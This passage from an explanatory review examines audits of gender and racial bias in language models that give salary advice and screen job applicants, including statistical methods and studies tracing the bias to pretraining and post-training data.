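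The top of the range is less reliable than the bottom. It comes from Llama in the senior role, for which the researchers generated the white and Native American results in a second run. The average gap was $4,640 in those two groups and $1,797 in the other four.

Telling the models to estimate pay from the name only, while still sending the whole résumé, widened the pay gap in eight of the ten combinations. Across five models and three instructions, giving the models a senior role with fairness training significantly narrowed the gap in seven cases and widened it in two.

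All five models are old as of late 2026. GPT-3.5 is retired, and the others (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) date from 2023 or 2024. The percentages may be different for the chatbots people use now.

### Separating the name from the wording

The men's and women's versions differed in more than gender, because the researchers had also described the two differently. To separate the causes, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each name line (the name, title and pronouns) with each set of descriptions. Some résumés now had a man's name with the women's wording, and others the reverse. With this design, the total gap is a simple sum:

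total gap = effect of the name line + effect of the wording

The table shows both effects on suggested pay, as a percentage of the average for the original women's versions. A positive number means suggested pay was higher with the man's name line or the men's wording, and an asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Name line | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
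| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | +1.49 | +1.29 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45* | +1.51 | +1.96 |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47* | +2.85 | +3.32 |

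The men's wording raised pay in all eight cases, but a line giving a man's name clearly did so in only four. In GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole gap. The headline range of 0.98% to 2.82% therefore does not measure what the models do when only the gender changes.

Part of the response to wording may be reasonable. Only men's versions could include "senior manager" or "board committee chair", while only women's could include "team lead" or "people manager". Someone who chairs a board committee may well earn more, whatever their gender. In the main experiment, when both versions of a résumé said "business leader" but their other descriptions differed, the average gap still favoured men in all ten combinations, but it was significant in only six.

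However, the effect of wording can't be dismissed. If women are more often described as supportive, by themselves or by their referees, a model that suggests less pay for supportive people will disadvantage women without using their gender, because the wording acts as a proxy for it. Keita and colleagues used stereotyped phrases generated by a language model and did not ask people to check them, so the size of this effect on real résumés is unknown.

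### Small differences in jobs and mixed results on race

The job lists for men and women overlapped little. In the recruiter role, the average overlap of the top five titles ranged from 0.127 for Mistral to 0.372 for GPT-4o-mini. But the repeated requests to GPT-4o-mini suggest that much of the difference between the lists could be random variation, and the other four models have no such baseline. The eight résumés used for the baseline were also different from those in the main test, so subtracting one overlap from the other isn't valid.

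The top job suggestion was managerial more often for men in all ten combinations, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and the difference was significant in eight. Phrases such as "senior manager" in the men's versions could have caused this, but the experiment that separated names from wording did not include job lists.

The short recommendations also used a larger share of warm adjectives for women and of assertive adjectives for men, but much of this difference came from repeating words that the researchers had put in the résumés. When the résumé wording was held constant, the name line had a significant effect on these measures in only one of 16 tests, where a man's name line made the language less assertive.

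The results for race were less consistent than those for gender. When the models acted as recruiters and were given the entire profile, the researchers made 30 comparisons between racial groups for each model and found 19 significant differences for GPT-3.5, five for Mistral and none for Llama. On average, Asian versions of the profiles ranked highest for pay, and white and Native American versions ranked lowest. A simple bias in favour of white applicants would not produce this ranking.

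These differences may also not be due to race. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions mentioned an additional language, which some employers would pay for. When the researchers asked four models to guess the group from the full profile, the models correctly identified the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. So the other versions were often compared with a profile whose race the model had not identified.

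### Newer models and salary negotiations

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sent the models 80,000 requests for advice about a job negotiation, giving women and men the same qualifications, experience and occupations. Only the first name and matching pronouns signalled gender, so the objection about added wording doesn't apply.

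All four models recommended a higher salary target for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude. Because the gap varied so much between models, Born and colleagues advise against relying on a single average. They used only names typical of white Americans, so the study provides no evidence about race.

The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. The prompts didn't mention children or any preference about working hours. A separate group of 500 US adults rated how closely each item matched the traditional role of caregiver or breadwinner. The differences between the models' rankings for women and men correlated with those ratings at 0.71.

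This looks like stereotyping, although a stereotype can be accurate on average. If more women than men want parental leave, the models' guess will suit many women. But a particular woman could have been asked what she wants, and the guess may leave out things that would help her career.

### When reproducing a real pay gap does harm

A model might suggest lower pay for women because women earn less. Salinas and colleagues found that the jobs ChatGPT suggested often followed the real shares of men and women in US occupations, but both models they tested understated the real differences in pay. Nghiem and colleagues compared 16 occupations and found that the gap between men's and women's median pay averaged 13% in US data, compared with about 1% or less in the models' recommendations.

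The US figures do not show that the models' gaps were too small. They compare all the men and women in an occupation, who may differ in experience and seniority, whereas the models were given identical biographies. To check whether a 1% gap is accurate, researchers would need the real pay of men and women with the same record, which neither study had. Even if the gap matched real pay, researchers would have to test the training data itself to show that the model had learned the gap from labour-market data.

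An accurate salary figure can also be bad advice. Suppose employers pay men $100,000 for a job and pay equally qualified women $95,000. If a woman asks what women in the job usually earn, $95,000 is the right answer, but if she asks what salary to request, the same answer could cost her $5,000 a year, because an employer willing to pay $100,000 has little reason to offer more than she asked for. With annual raises of 3%, the loss would total about $57,000 over ten years. Her lower salary would also enter the data on what women earn.

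Pay advice from a model can account for discrimination by mentioning that an employer might react badly to a woman who asks for as much as a man, while still giving her the full pay range for the job. If the advice lowers the number without telling her, she can't decide whether to take that risk, and she is unlikely to notice, because she never sees the answer a man would have received. Similarly, a woman who is a qualified engineer gains nothing from being shown administrative jobs because many other women hold them.

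How much harm this does depends on whether people follow the advice and how employers respond. Born and colleagues measured only what the models recommended, and say that finding out how the advice affects careers would require following real people over time.

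## Testing language models that screen applicants

Employers also use language models to decide whom to interview. These decisions are easier to test than career advice because the tester can ask for a yes or no. The usual method is a paired audit, like those economists have run on human employers, in which the tester changes the applicant's name and counts how often the decision changes.

### Building the pairs

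*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) audited fourteen models this way, using names and résumés modelled on two field experiments with human employers. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, job history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Borrowing the names makes it easier to compare models with people. However, the experiments are famous, so a model may associate the names with tests of discrimination and treat them differently from the names of real applicants.

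The researchers took 6,006 real US ads for entry-level jobs, which they found by searching job titles for words such as "analyst", "coordinator" and "assistant". They made four pairs for each ad, or 24,024 in all. To test for gender bias, they used a man's and a woman's name from each racial group, which produced 48,048 male-female pairs.

The model was prompted to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether one candidate should go on to a phone interview. The prompt included the firm, title, location and date of the ad, but no description of the work. With so little other information, the candidate's name may have influenced the answer more than it would in a full application.

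The researchers also set the model's temperature to zero, so it always gave its most probable answer. With this setting, the test can miss a preference. If "yes" has a probability of 95% with one name and 55% with the other, the model answers "yes" to both and the test records no difference.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

A pair in which both candidates get the same answer doesn't show which one the model prefers. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, there were 953 pairs in which only the white name got a yes and 443 in which only the Black name did. If b and c stand for these two numbers and n for the number of pairs, the gap is:

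(b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses would normally give between about 661 and 735 heads. The test statistic measures how far the real split is from an even one:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 = 186

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. Treating the white and Black candidates as two unrelated groups would give weaker evidence (a z of about 8 instead of about 14), because differences between jobs and résumés, which cancel out within each pair, would add noise.

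The four pairs for one ad share a job and a firm, so their results aren't independent. Gao and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 ads at random from their list, with repeats allowed, recalculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

Tests of fourteen models also need a correction for false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a racial gap is statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.0036.

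Names can affect decisions even when the gap is near zero. With GPT-oss-120b, changing the name changed the decision in 2,803 pairs (12%), but 1,382 of these favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name. The model may have reacted to particular names, or many decisions may have been so close that any change reversed them. As with the job lists, swapping two names from the same group would give a baseline.

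### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the models roughly in order of release. A positive gap means white names or men's names got a yes more often, and an asterisk marks a gap that could be due to chance after the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Share who got a yes (race test) | White minus Black, in points | Men minus women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
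| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40* | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
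| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male candidates. None of the thirteen later models clearly favoured white candidates, and seven clearly favoured Black ones. Without the correction, Gemini and Grok would also count as clearly favouring Black candidates, bringing the total to nine. Of the twelve later models with results for gender, nine clearly favoured women and none clearly favoured men.

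Most of these gaps are small, and only one brings an impact ratio below 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku advanced about 22% of the men and 28% of the women, a ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 92% of white candidates and 90% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.98. But it rejected few candidates, and its rejection rate was about a quarter higher for Black candidates than for white ones.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the profiles should have been similar. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

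### Comparison with human employers

Gao and colleagues write that the racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found among human employers. Bommasani and colleagues also used that field experiment, which involved about 83,000 fictitious applications, as a comparison. But the abstract of the 2022 paper gives the gap as 2.1 points, and other recent papers quote that figure.

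According to Gao and colleagues, the 1.6-point figure is the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. The experimenters assigned names at random, so this adjustment should hardly change the average, and it is unclear why the figure is lower. The 2.1-point figure is safer to use. The choice affects the comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose margin of error (1.82 to 2.43 points) includes 2.1 but lies entirely above 1.6. If the human gap is 2.1 points, the model's gap is about the same.

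Percentage points are also a poor way to compare screeners with very different selection rates. Caliskan and colleagues reused applicant names from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which white names had a 50% advantage in callbacks. That advantage was only 3.2 percentage points, because employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names. The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is a relative advantage of only 2%, because the model approved nearly everyone.

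### How far the reversal holds

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested more of the older models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which comes from a 2024 master's thesis. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral, Gemini and three sizes of LLaMA 2 whether they would hire the people described in 120 real résumés. The résumés carried either common men's and women's names or neutral names followed by pronouns.

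Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely than men to get a yes. A preference for women was therefore already common among models of roughly GPT-3.5's generation, at least with this prompt. This makes it doubtful that the gender gap changed because of a difference between generations. Gerszberg and colleagues did not test race.

Another limitation is that many of the later models among the fourteen are small or cheap versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4, and size may affect the results. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had no clear gap.

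Gao and colleagues also turned off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning before it answers, though an employer might well leave it on and ask for an explanation. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models for reasons, the models hired between 15% and 40% fewer people, so the format of the answer alone can change the results considerably. Asking for reasons did not consistently reduce the gender gap.

Newer models aren't consistently closer to neutral. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap moved closer to zero across three OpenAI models, from 2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model they tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

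They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that developers' alignment methods caused both preferences. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the two preferences is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the strongest preference for women but no clear racial gap. Because the correlation depends on one model, it is weak evidence of a common cause.

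The finding about the later models is better supported. These models came from eight developers, and none clearly preferred white names. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they suspect post-training is the cause. Karvonen and Marks found that such gaps can grow when the prompt contains realistic details about the employer.

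### Why other audits disagree

A screening tool can use a language model without prompting it. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated screening as a document search that ranked résumés by how close their embeddings were to the job description's. The search favored White names in 85% of comparisons, according to a summary by Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. In Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan identify Black men as especially disadvantaged.

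The 85% is a share of comparisons, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were. Still, the result is in the opposite direction from those for most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit. A plausible reason is that post-training mainly shapes a model's answers, and an embedding search doesn't produce any. Running both methods on the same model and résumés would test this.

An average for race can also hide opposite effects for men and women. In an experiment they summarise in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores.

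Gao and colleagues could have used their profiles to check for a similar penalty for Black men, but they reported only the combined gaps, so their results don't rule one out.

Results also depend on whether a model judges applicants one at a time or side by side. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between a man's and a woman's résumé, and they picked the woman's more often across a range of professions. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) adds that men's and women's ratings were more similar when models rated résumés individually.

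Making a model choose between two candidates can turn a tiny preference into a large difference in who is chosen. If a model scores a man and a woman 8 out of 10 each but always breaks ties in favour of the woman, the average scores are equal but the woman wins every time. A model may also favour the résumé it sees first, so a tester has to submit each pair in both orders.

Like Nghiem and colleagues, Gerszberg and colleagues found that language models can favor one group in hiring and another in pay. The models rated women's qualifications higher than men's, but most offered women less pay. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar.

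Most audits don't examine the wording of the job ad. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 40 ads, half with assertive words such as "competitive" and half with cooperative ones such as "supportive". They asked six small models how well each job suited a candidate described as male or female.

Women averaged 6.72 out of 10 for the assertive ads and 7.53 for the cooperative ones, while men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret women's lower average for the assertive ads as a penalty. However, women scored only 0.13 points below men for those ads, and 0.42 above them for the cooperative ones. The two sets of ads also had different job titles, such as regional director and patient care coordinator, but most of the difference in women's scores remained when the models were given only the text below the title.

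To test for racial bias, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 ads with the same job title. One version promised equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

| Candidate's stated race | Average score, equal opportunity ads | Average score, cultural fit ads |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
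| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Mentioning cultural fit in the job ad lowered scores most for Black candidates, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for non-white candidates. But white candidates had the lowest score with both kinds of ad, and the wording removed most of the other groups' advantage.

These differences look much larger than those in the yes-or-no audit, perhaps because the prompt stated the candidate's race instead of hinting at it with a name. Some of the equal opportunity ads also welcomed people from under-represented groups, so a model could reasonably rate those jobs as more suitable for them.

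### Résumés that the models wrote themselves

An applicant may now use one language model to write a résumé that another model then screens. *Automating inequality?*, a study published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, tested both steps. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) and Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) describe the experiment. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers varied the applicant's gender at random, then had models score the résumés and suggest pay.

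The models described women more often than men as friendly and ready to help colleagues. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time. Guilbeault and colleagues found a related pattern in more than 34,500 résumés that ChatGPT wrote for 54 occupations. The résumés portrayed women as younger and less experienced, according to Stanford's business school.

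At the screening stage, the average gap between women's and men's scores was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and about 2.7% higher where they hold more than 80%. A company that checked only the average would have found no bias, as with the pooled figures for pymetrics.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says this could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. The explanation may apply to the audit of fourteen models, which used ads with words such as "coordinator" and "assistant" in the title. If women hold most of those jobs, the PNAS study would predict a preference for women. Gao and colleagues did not report results by occupation, so this remains a guess.

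Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same two-way pattern in Mexico. They had one language model score more than 14,000 invented CVs, changing only the name and stated gender. A CV scored higher with a man's name and gender for traditionally male jobs such as truck driver, and with a woman's for nursing or primary teaching.

Small differences in scores can have larger effects when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose men's scores average 75 and women's 73, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is 75, 50% of men pass but only 45% of women. In the PNAS study's simulated hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen. A human reviewer may not correct this disparity. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated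 AI's help and followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time.

The PNAS researchers also measured the effects of writing and scoring separately. When they changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, the scores could change, so the models were reacting to gender itself. The wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model scored it. Giving the models detailed facts about education and experience made the résumés more alike but did not remove the bias in scoring.

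Suggested pay was less balanced than the screening scores. When gender was stated, the models suggested 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps. When names replaced the stated gender, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, and GPT-5.4 suggested more.

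Carrasco Farré reports that telling the models to be neutral barely changed the bias, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

An earlier version of the study gave a simpler account. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues wrote in a 2024 seminar abstract, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, that the models "discriminate against women", especially in male-dominated occupations. The change could reflect newer models, a different analysis or a different mix of jobs. The published experiment was in English, used the US labour market and did not follow any real applicants.

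Checking each occupation separately takes many more pairs. A tester needs about 1,000 pairs per occupation to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap, assuming the same share of discordant pairs. Correcting for the number of tests raises that figure. Covering 98 occupations would take roughly 100,000 pairs for each model, which would be impractical with human employers but is feasible with a language model. Gao and colleagues collected almost half as many for their gender test.

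## Finding out whether the training data caused the bias

The audits of hiring models measured which applicants the models preferred, but they couldn't establish where the preferences came from. If the training data caused them, different data would have led to different preferences, so the direct test is to change the data and retrain the model. That is expensive, and most companies keep their data private, so researchers often have to rely on weaker evidence. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

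| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output resembles the data or the workforce | Very little | Coincidence, or a preference that has nothing to do with the job |
| Occupations with more women in the data also have more women in the output | The same preference for one gender in every job | Anything else that follows the same pattern, such as a hand-written rule |
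| The output changes between two stages of training | Causes that were the same at both stages | Which part of the new stage made the difference |
| The output changes after retraining on altered data | Causes that were the same in both training runs | Further causes of the same bias, and whether other models behave alike |

### When the output resembles the workforce

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, had the smallest version of GPT-2 complete 396,000 sentences such as "The woman works as a". They matched 44 of the 50 jobs it named most often to US workforce data. In jobs where women are under 25% of workers, GPT-2's answers included 8.7 percentage points more women than the real workforce, on average. In jobs where women are over 75%, its answers included 6.5 points fewer. By this measure, GPT-2's answers were less segregated by gender than the US labour market.

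But the model also gave women a much narrower range of jobs. Five jobs (waitress, nurse, maid, receptionist and teacher) made up 41% of its answers for women, while the five most common jobs among American women employ 17% of them. The two results are compatible because the first compares men and women within each job, and the second measures how women are spread across jobs. For example, a model can slightly overstate the share of mechanics who are women and still give "waitress" as the job for one woman in seven.

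Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write more about exceptions, such as men who are secretaries, and that this moved GPT-2's output towards an even gender split. They didn't check this against GPT-2's training text, so a match between the output and the workforce is hard to interpret. The text may have had the same gender shares as the workforce, and GPT-2 may have reproduced them. Or the text may have been more skewed, and something else may have reduced the skew in the output.

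A model can agree with official statistics for many occupations even if it ignores which occupation it is given. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, tested whether ten older models treated each occupation as mostly female, mostly male or balanced. The smaller RoBERTa model agreed with US figures for 42.8% of occupations, but it was right only about mostly female ones. It had apparently linked almost every job with women.

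### Counting men and women in an open corpus

A correlation across occupations is better evidence, because a model that gives the same answer for every job can't produce one. Measuring the correlation requires the training text, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, releases its OLMo language models together with their training data.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared OLMo 7B with Dolma, its training corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had three versions of the model write over three million texts about people in these occupations, and classified each text by its gendered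 words.

To measure the skew, they used the distance from an even split:

distance = ½ × (|women's share − 0.5| + |men's share − 0.5|)

Homemaker was the occupation with the highest share of women's words in Dolma, at 84.8%. Its distance from an even split is ½ × (0.348 + 0.348) = 0.348. The distance is 0 for an even split and 0.5 for an occupation that appears with only one gender.

| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share compared with Dolma |
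|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | – |
| Base model (pretraining only) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| After further training on preferred answers | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model was more skewed than its training data, which is called bias amplification. The final model has the same average distance from an even gender split as Dolma, but its biases differ. The distance ignores direction, so an occupation with 25% women and one with 75% women both score 0.25. In healthcare support jobs, the distance was 0.01 in Dolma and 0.37 in the final model, because women's share had risen by about 34 points.

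The last column also needs careful reading, because Thaler and colleagues call any rise in women's share an amplification. If women are 20% of an occupation in the data, a rise of 10 points, to 30%, makes the output less skewed.

Some of the base model's amplification may also come from how the researchers counted gendered words. In Dolma, they counted every gendered word near an occupation, but in the model's texts, they kept only those that used words for one gender. Suppose each text contains two gendered words, and each is male 75% of the time, independently of the other. Then 56.25% of texts have two male words, 6.25% have two female words, and the rest are mixed. Discarding the mixed texts reduces women's share to 6.25/62.5 = 10%, although 25% of the model's gendered words were female. Real texts are usually about one person, so the distortion would be smaller, but it would be in the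 same direction as the reported amplification.

Women's share in the base model's texts closely followed their share in Dolma across occupations, whichever prompts and randomness settings the researchers used. This correlation doesn't depend on the exact size of the skew. For the two later versions, the correlation was moderate to low.

For a base model, this is fairly good evidence that the text was the source, because a base model starts from random numbers and learns only from text. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, observed this in a much smaller model trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. During training, its embeddings for 54 occupations moved further towards one gender or the other. Their positions came to correlate with the real shares of men and women in those jobs, at about 0.4, although the model was never trained on any labour statistics.

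The model associated common words with a gender sooner than rare ones. "Nurse", which occurred 783 times in the text, became associated with women early in training, while "receptionist", which occurred 66 times, took longer. But simple counts of which words appeared near each other explained only part of the pattern, so an auditor who finds balanced counts in a corpus can't conclude that a model trained on it will be unbiased.

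### What post-training changed

The pretraining text can't by itself explain why OLMo 7B went from too few women to too many, because all three versions learned from the same text. Thaler and colleagues therefore looked at the post-training data. In the example answers, words for men made up 61% of the gendered words that appeared with occupations, and 72% in computing and mathematics. This data is still skewed towards men, but less than Dolma, which fits the fine-tuned model's move towards an even split.

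The next stage used pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. The imbalance between men's and women's words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Both sets leaned towards men, but the resulting model wrote about women more often in most occupations.

The training method, direct preference optimisation, could produce this result because it makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, so the model learns from the differences between them. If the rejected answers contain more men, the model can learn to avoid words associated with men, and the method does not stop this shift at an even split. Thaler and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. They did not test it by retraining the model on different pairs, and they acknowledge that they did not examine the post-training data in depth.

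Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested the newer OLMo 3 at four stages of training: the base model, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told their gender, 9,600 stories in all. A second model classified each worker as a man or a woman, and was right for 90.5% of stories where the gender was known.

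Compared with the base model, the odds that OLMo 3 wrote about a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. How much this changes the probability depends on the share of women the base model gives an occupation. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a share of 50% to 76%, and a share of 10% to 26%.

Post-training did not remove the stereotypes about particular jobs. Compared with an artist, a secretary still had about eight times the odds of being written as a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth of the odds. When the prompt stated the person's gender, stories about men were clearly more varied in content than the base model's at every stage of post-training. Stories about women were slightly more varied after fine-tuning, but not clearly different from the base model's after the two later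 stages.

Gadhia and colleagues then checked whether the fine-tuning data explained the shift towards women. The data contained 7.7% more women's words than men's (about 2.41 million against 2.24 million), but most mentions of occupations referred to men. They conclude that neither imbalance explains the shift.

That conclusion is right about the two figures, but it doesn't rule out the training data as a cause of the bias. The researchers identified the gender of the people in each occupation only from what users had written, but fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce the answers, not the users' questions. If the answers described more engineers as women, the researchers would have missed it in this part of the audit. They also didn't audit the preference data, even though Thaler and colleagues' results suggest that small differences there could matter.

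In both OLMo studies, the researchers gave the base model the beginning of a passage, because a base model can only continue a text, but they gave the later versions instructions. Any comparison with the base model therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. The three later stages of OLMo 3 all received the same prompts, but the 95% confidence intervals for their odds ratios (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62) overlap heavily, so it isn't clear that the bias grew at each stage.

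Still, the direction is the same in both studies, and it fits the suspicion that post-training is why later hiring models tend to favour women. Writing a story about an invented engineer is a different task from choosing between two applicants, so testing the hiring models at each stage of training would be more convincing.

### Two base models that disagree

The two models differed before any post-training. OLMo 7B wrote about a smaller share of women than Dolma contained, and Dolma already had a smaller share than the US workforce in most occupations. The base version of OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered. Both studies compared their results with US labour statistics, so the choice of reference population doesn't explain the disagreement.

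The training text might have caused the bias. OLMo 3 was trained on a different corpus, and newer web text may include writing by chatbots that already favour women. But Gadhia and colleagues didn't count the mentions of men and women in that corpus, so this is a guess.

The prompts were also very different. Thaler and colleagues used fragments such as "The carpenter works" and looked for gendered words in the model's output. Gadhia and colleagues' prompt mentioned filling in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. A model may choose a woman more often when it has to invent a person than when it only uses a pronoun partway through a sentence.

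Finally, the studies identified gender differently. If a story calls the carpenter Maria without using a pronoun or other gendered word, Gadhia and colleagues' classifier can count her as a woman, but Thaler and colleagues' word list would leave her out. Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily by giving both base models both sets of prompts and using one classifier for all the results. If the difference remained, the corpora would be the most likely cause.

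### Intervening inside the model

Another approach is to change a trained model's internal numbers and see whether its decisions change. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this with three small open models. For each model, they averaged the internal numbers for sentences in which people described themselves as experts, then subtracted the average for sentences in which people described themselves as beginners. They interpret the resulting direction as expertise.

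They then added or subtracted this direction while the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job, which changed the models' hiring decisions. Google's Gemma 2 2B normally recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates. Adding the direction raised the rate to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. In Llama 3 8B, subtracting it cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

The connection between the expertise scores and race or gender is much less certain. When users asked career questions and stated their group, the scores varied between groups, though not always in the expected direction. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, scores were relatively high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. For the hiring task, the paper's main text reports that the internal scores differed between groups, but its appendix reports no significant difference by race or gender in either the scores or the hiring rates.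 With only 111 résumés, the margin of error on a hiring rate was up to 9 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a small gap.

Even a clear result would locate the cause inside the model without identifying the data it came from. Van der Wal and colleagues found that removing gender from their model's word embeddings reduced its bias in a later test, but this doesn't identify the data responsible either. Fuentes and Mueller's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models provides slightly more evidence about where the bias originated. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order, which would be consistent with the bias originating in pretraining.

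### Removing or rewriting the training text

The strongest evidence comes from changing the text and training again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined how much a single document contributes to bias:

contribution of a document = bias with the document − bias after removing it and retraining

If an embedding has an effect size of 1.350 on a word association test, and 1.348 after retraining without one article, that article contributed 0.002 to the measured bias. A negative contribution means that the article reduced the bias.

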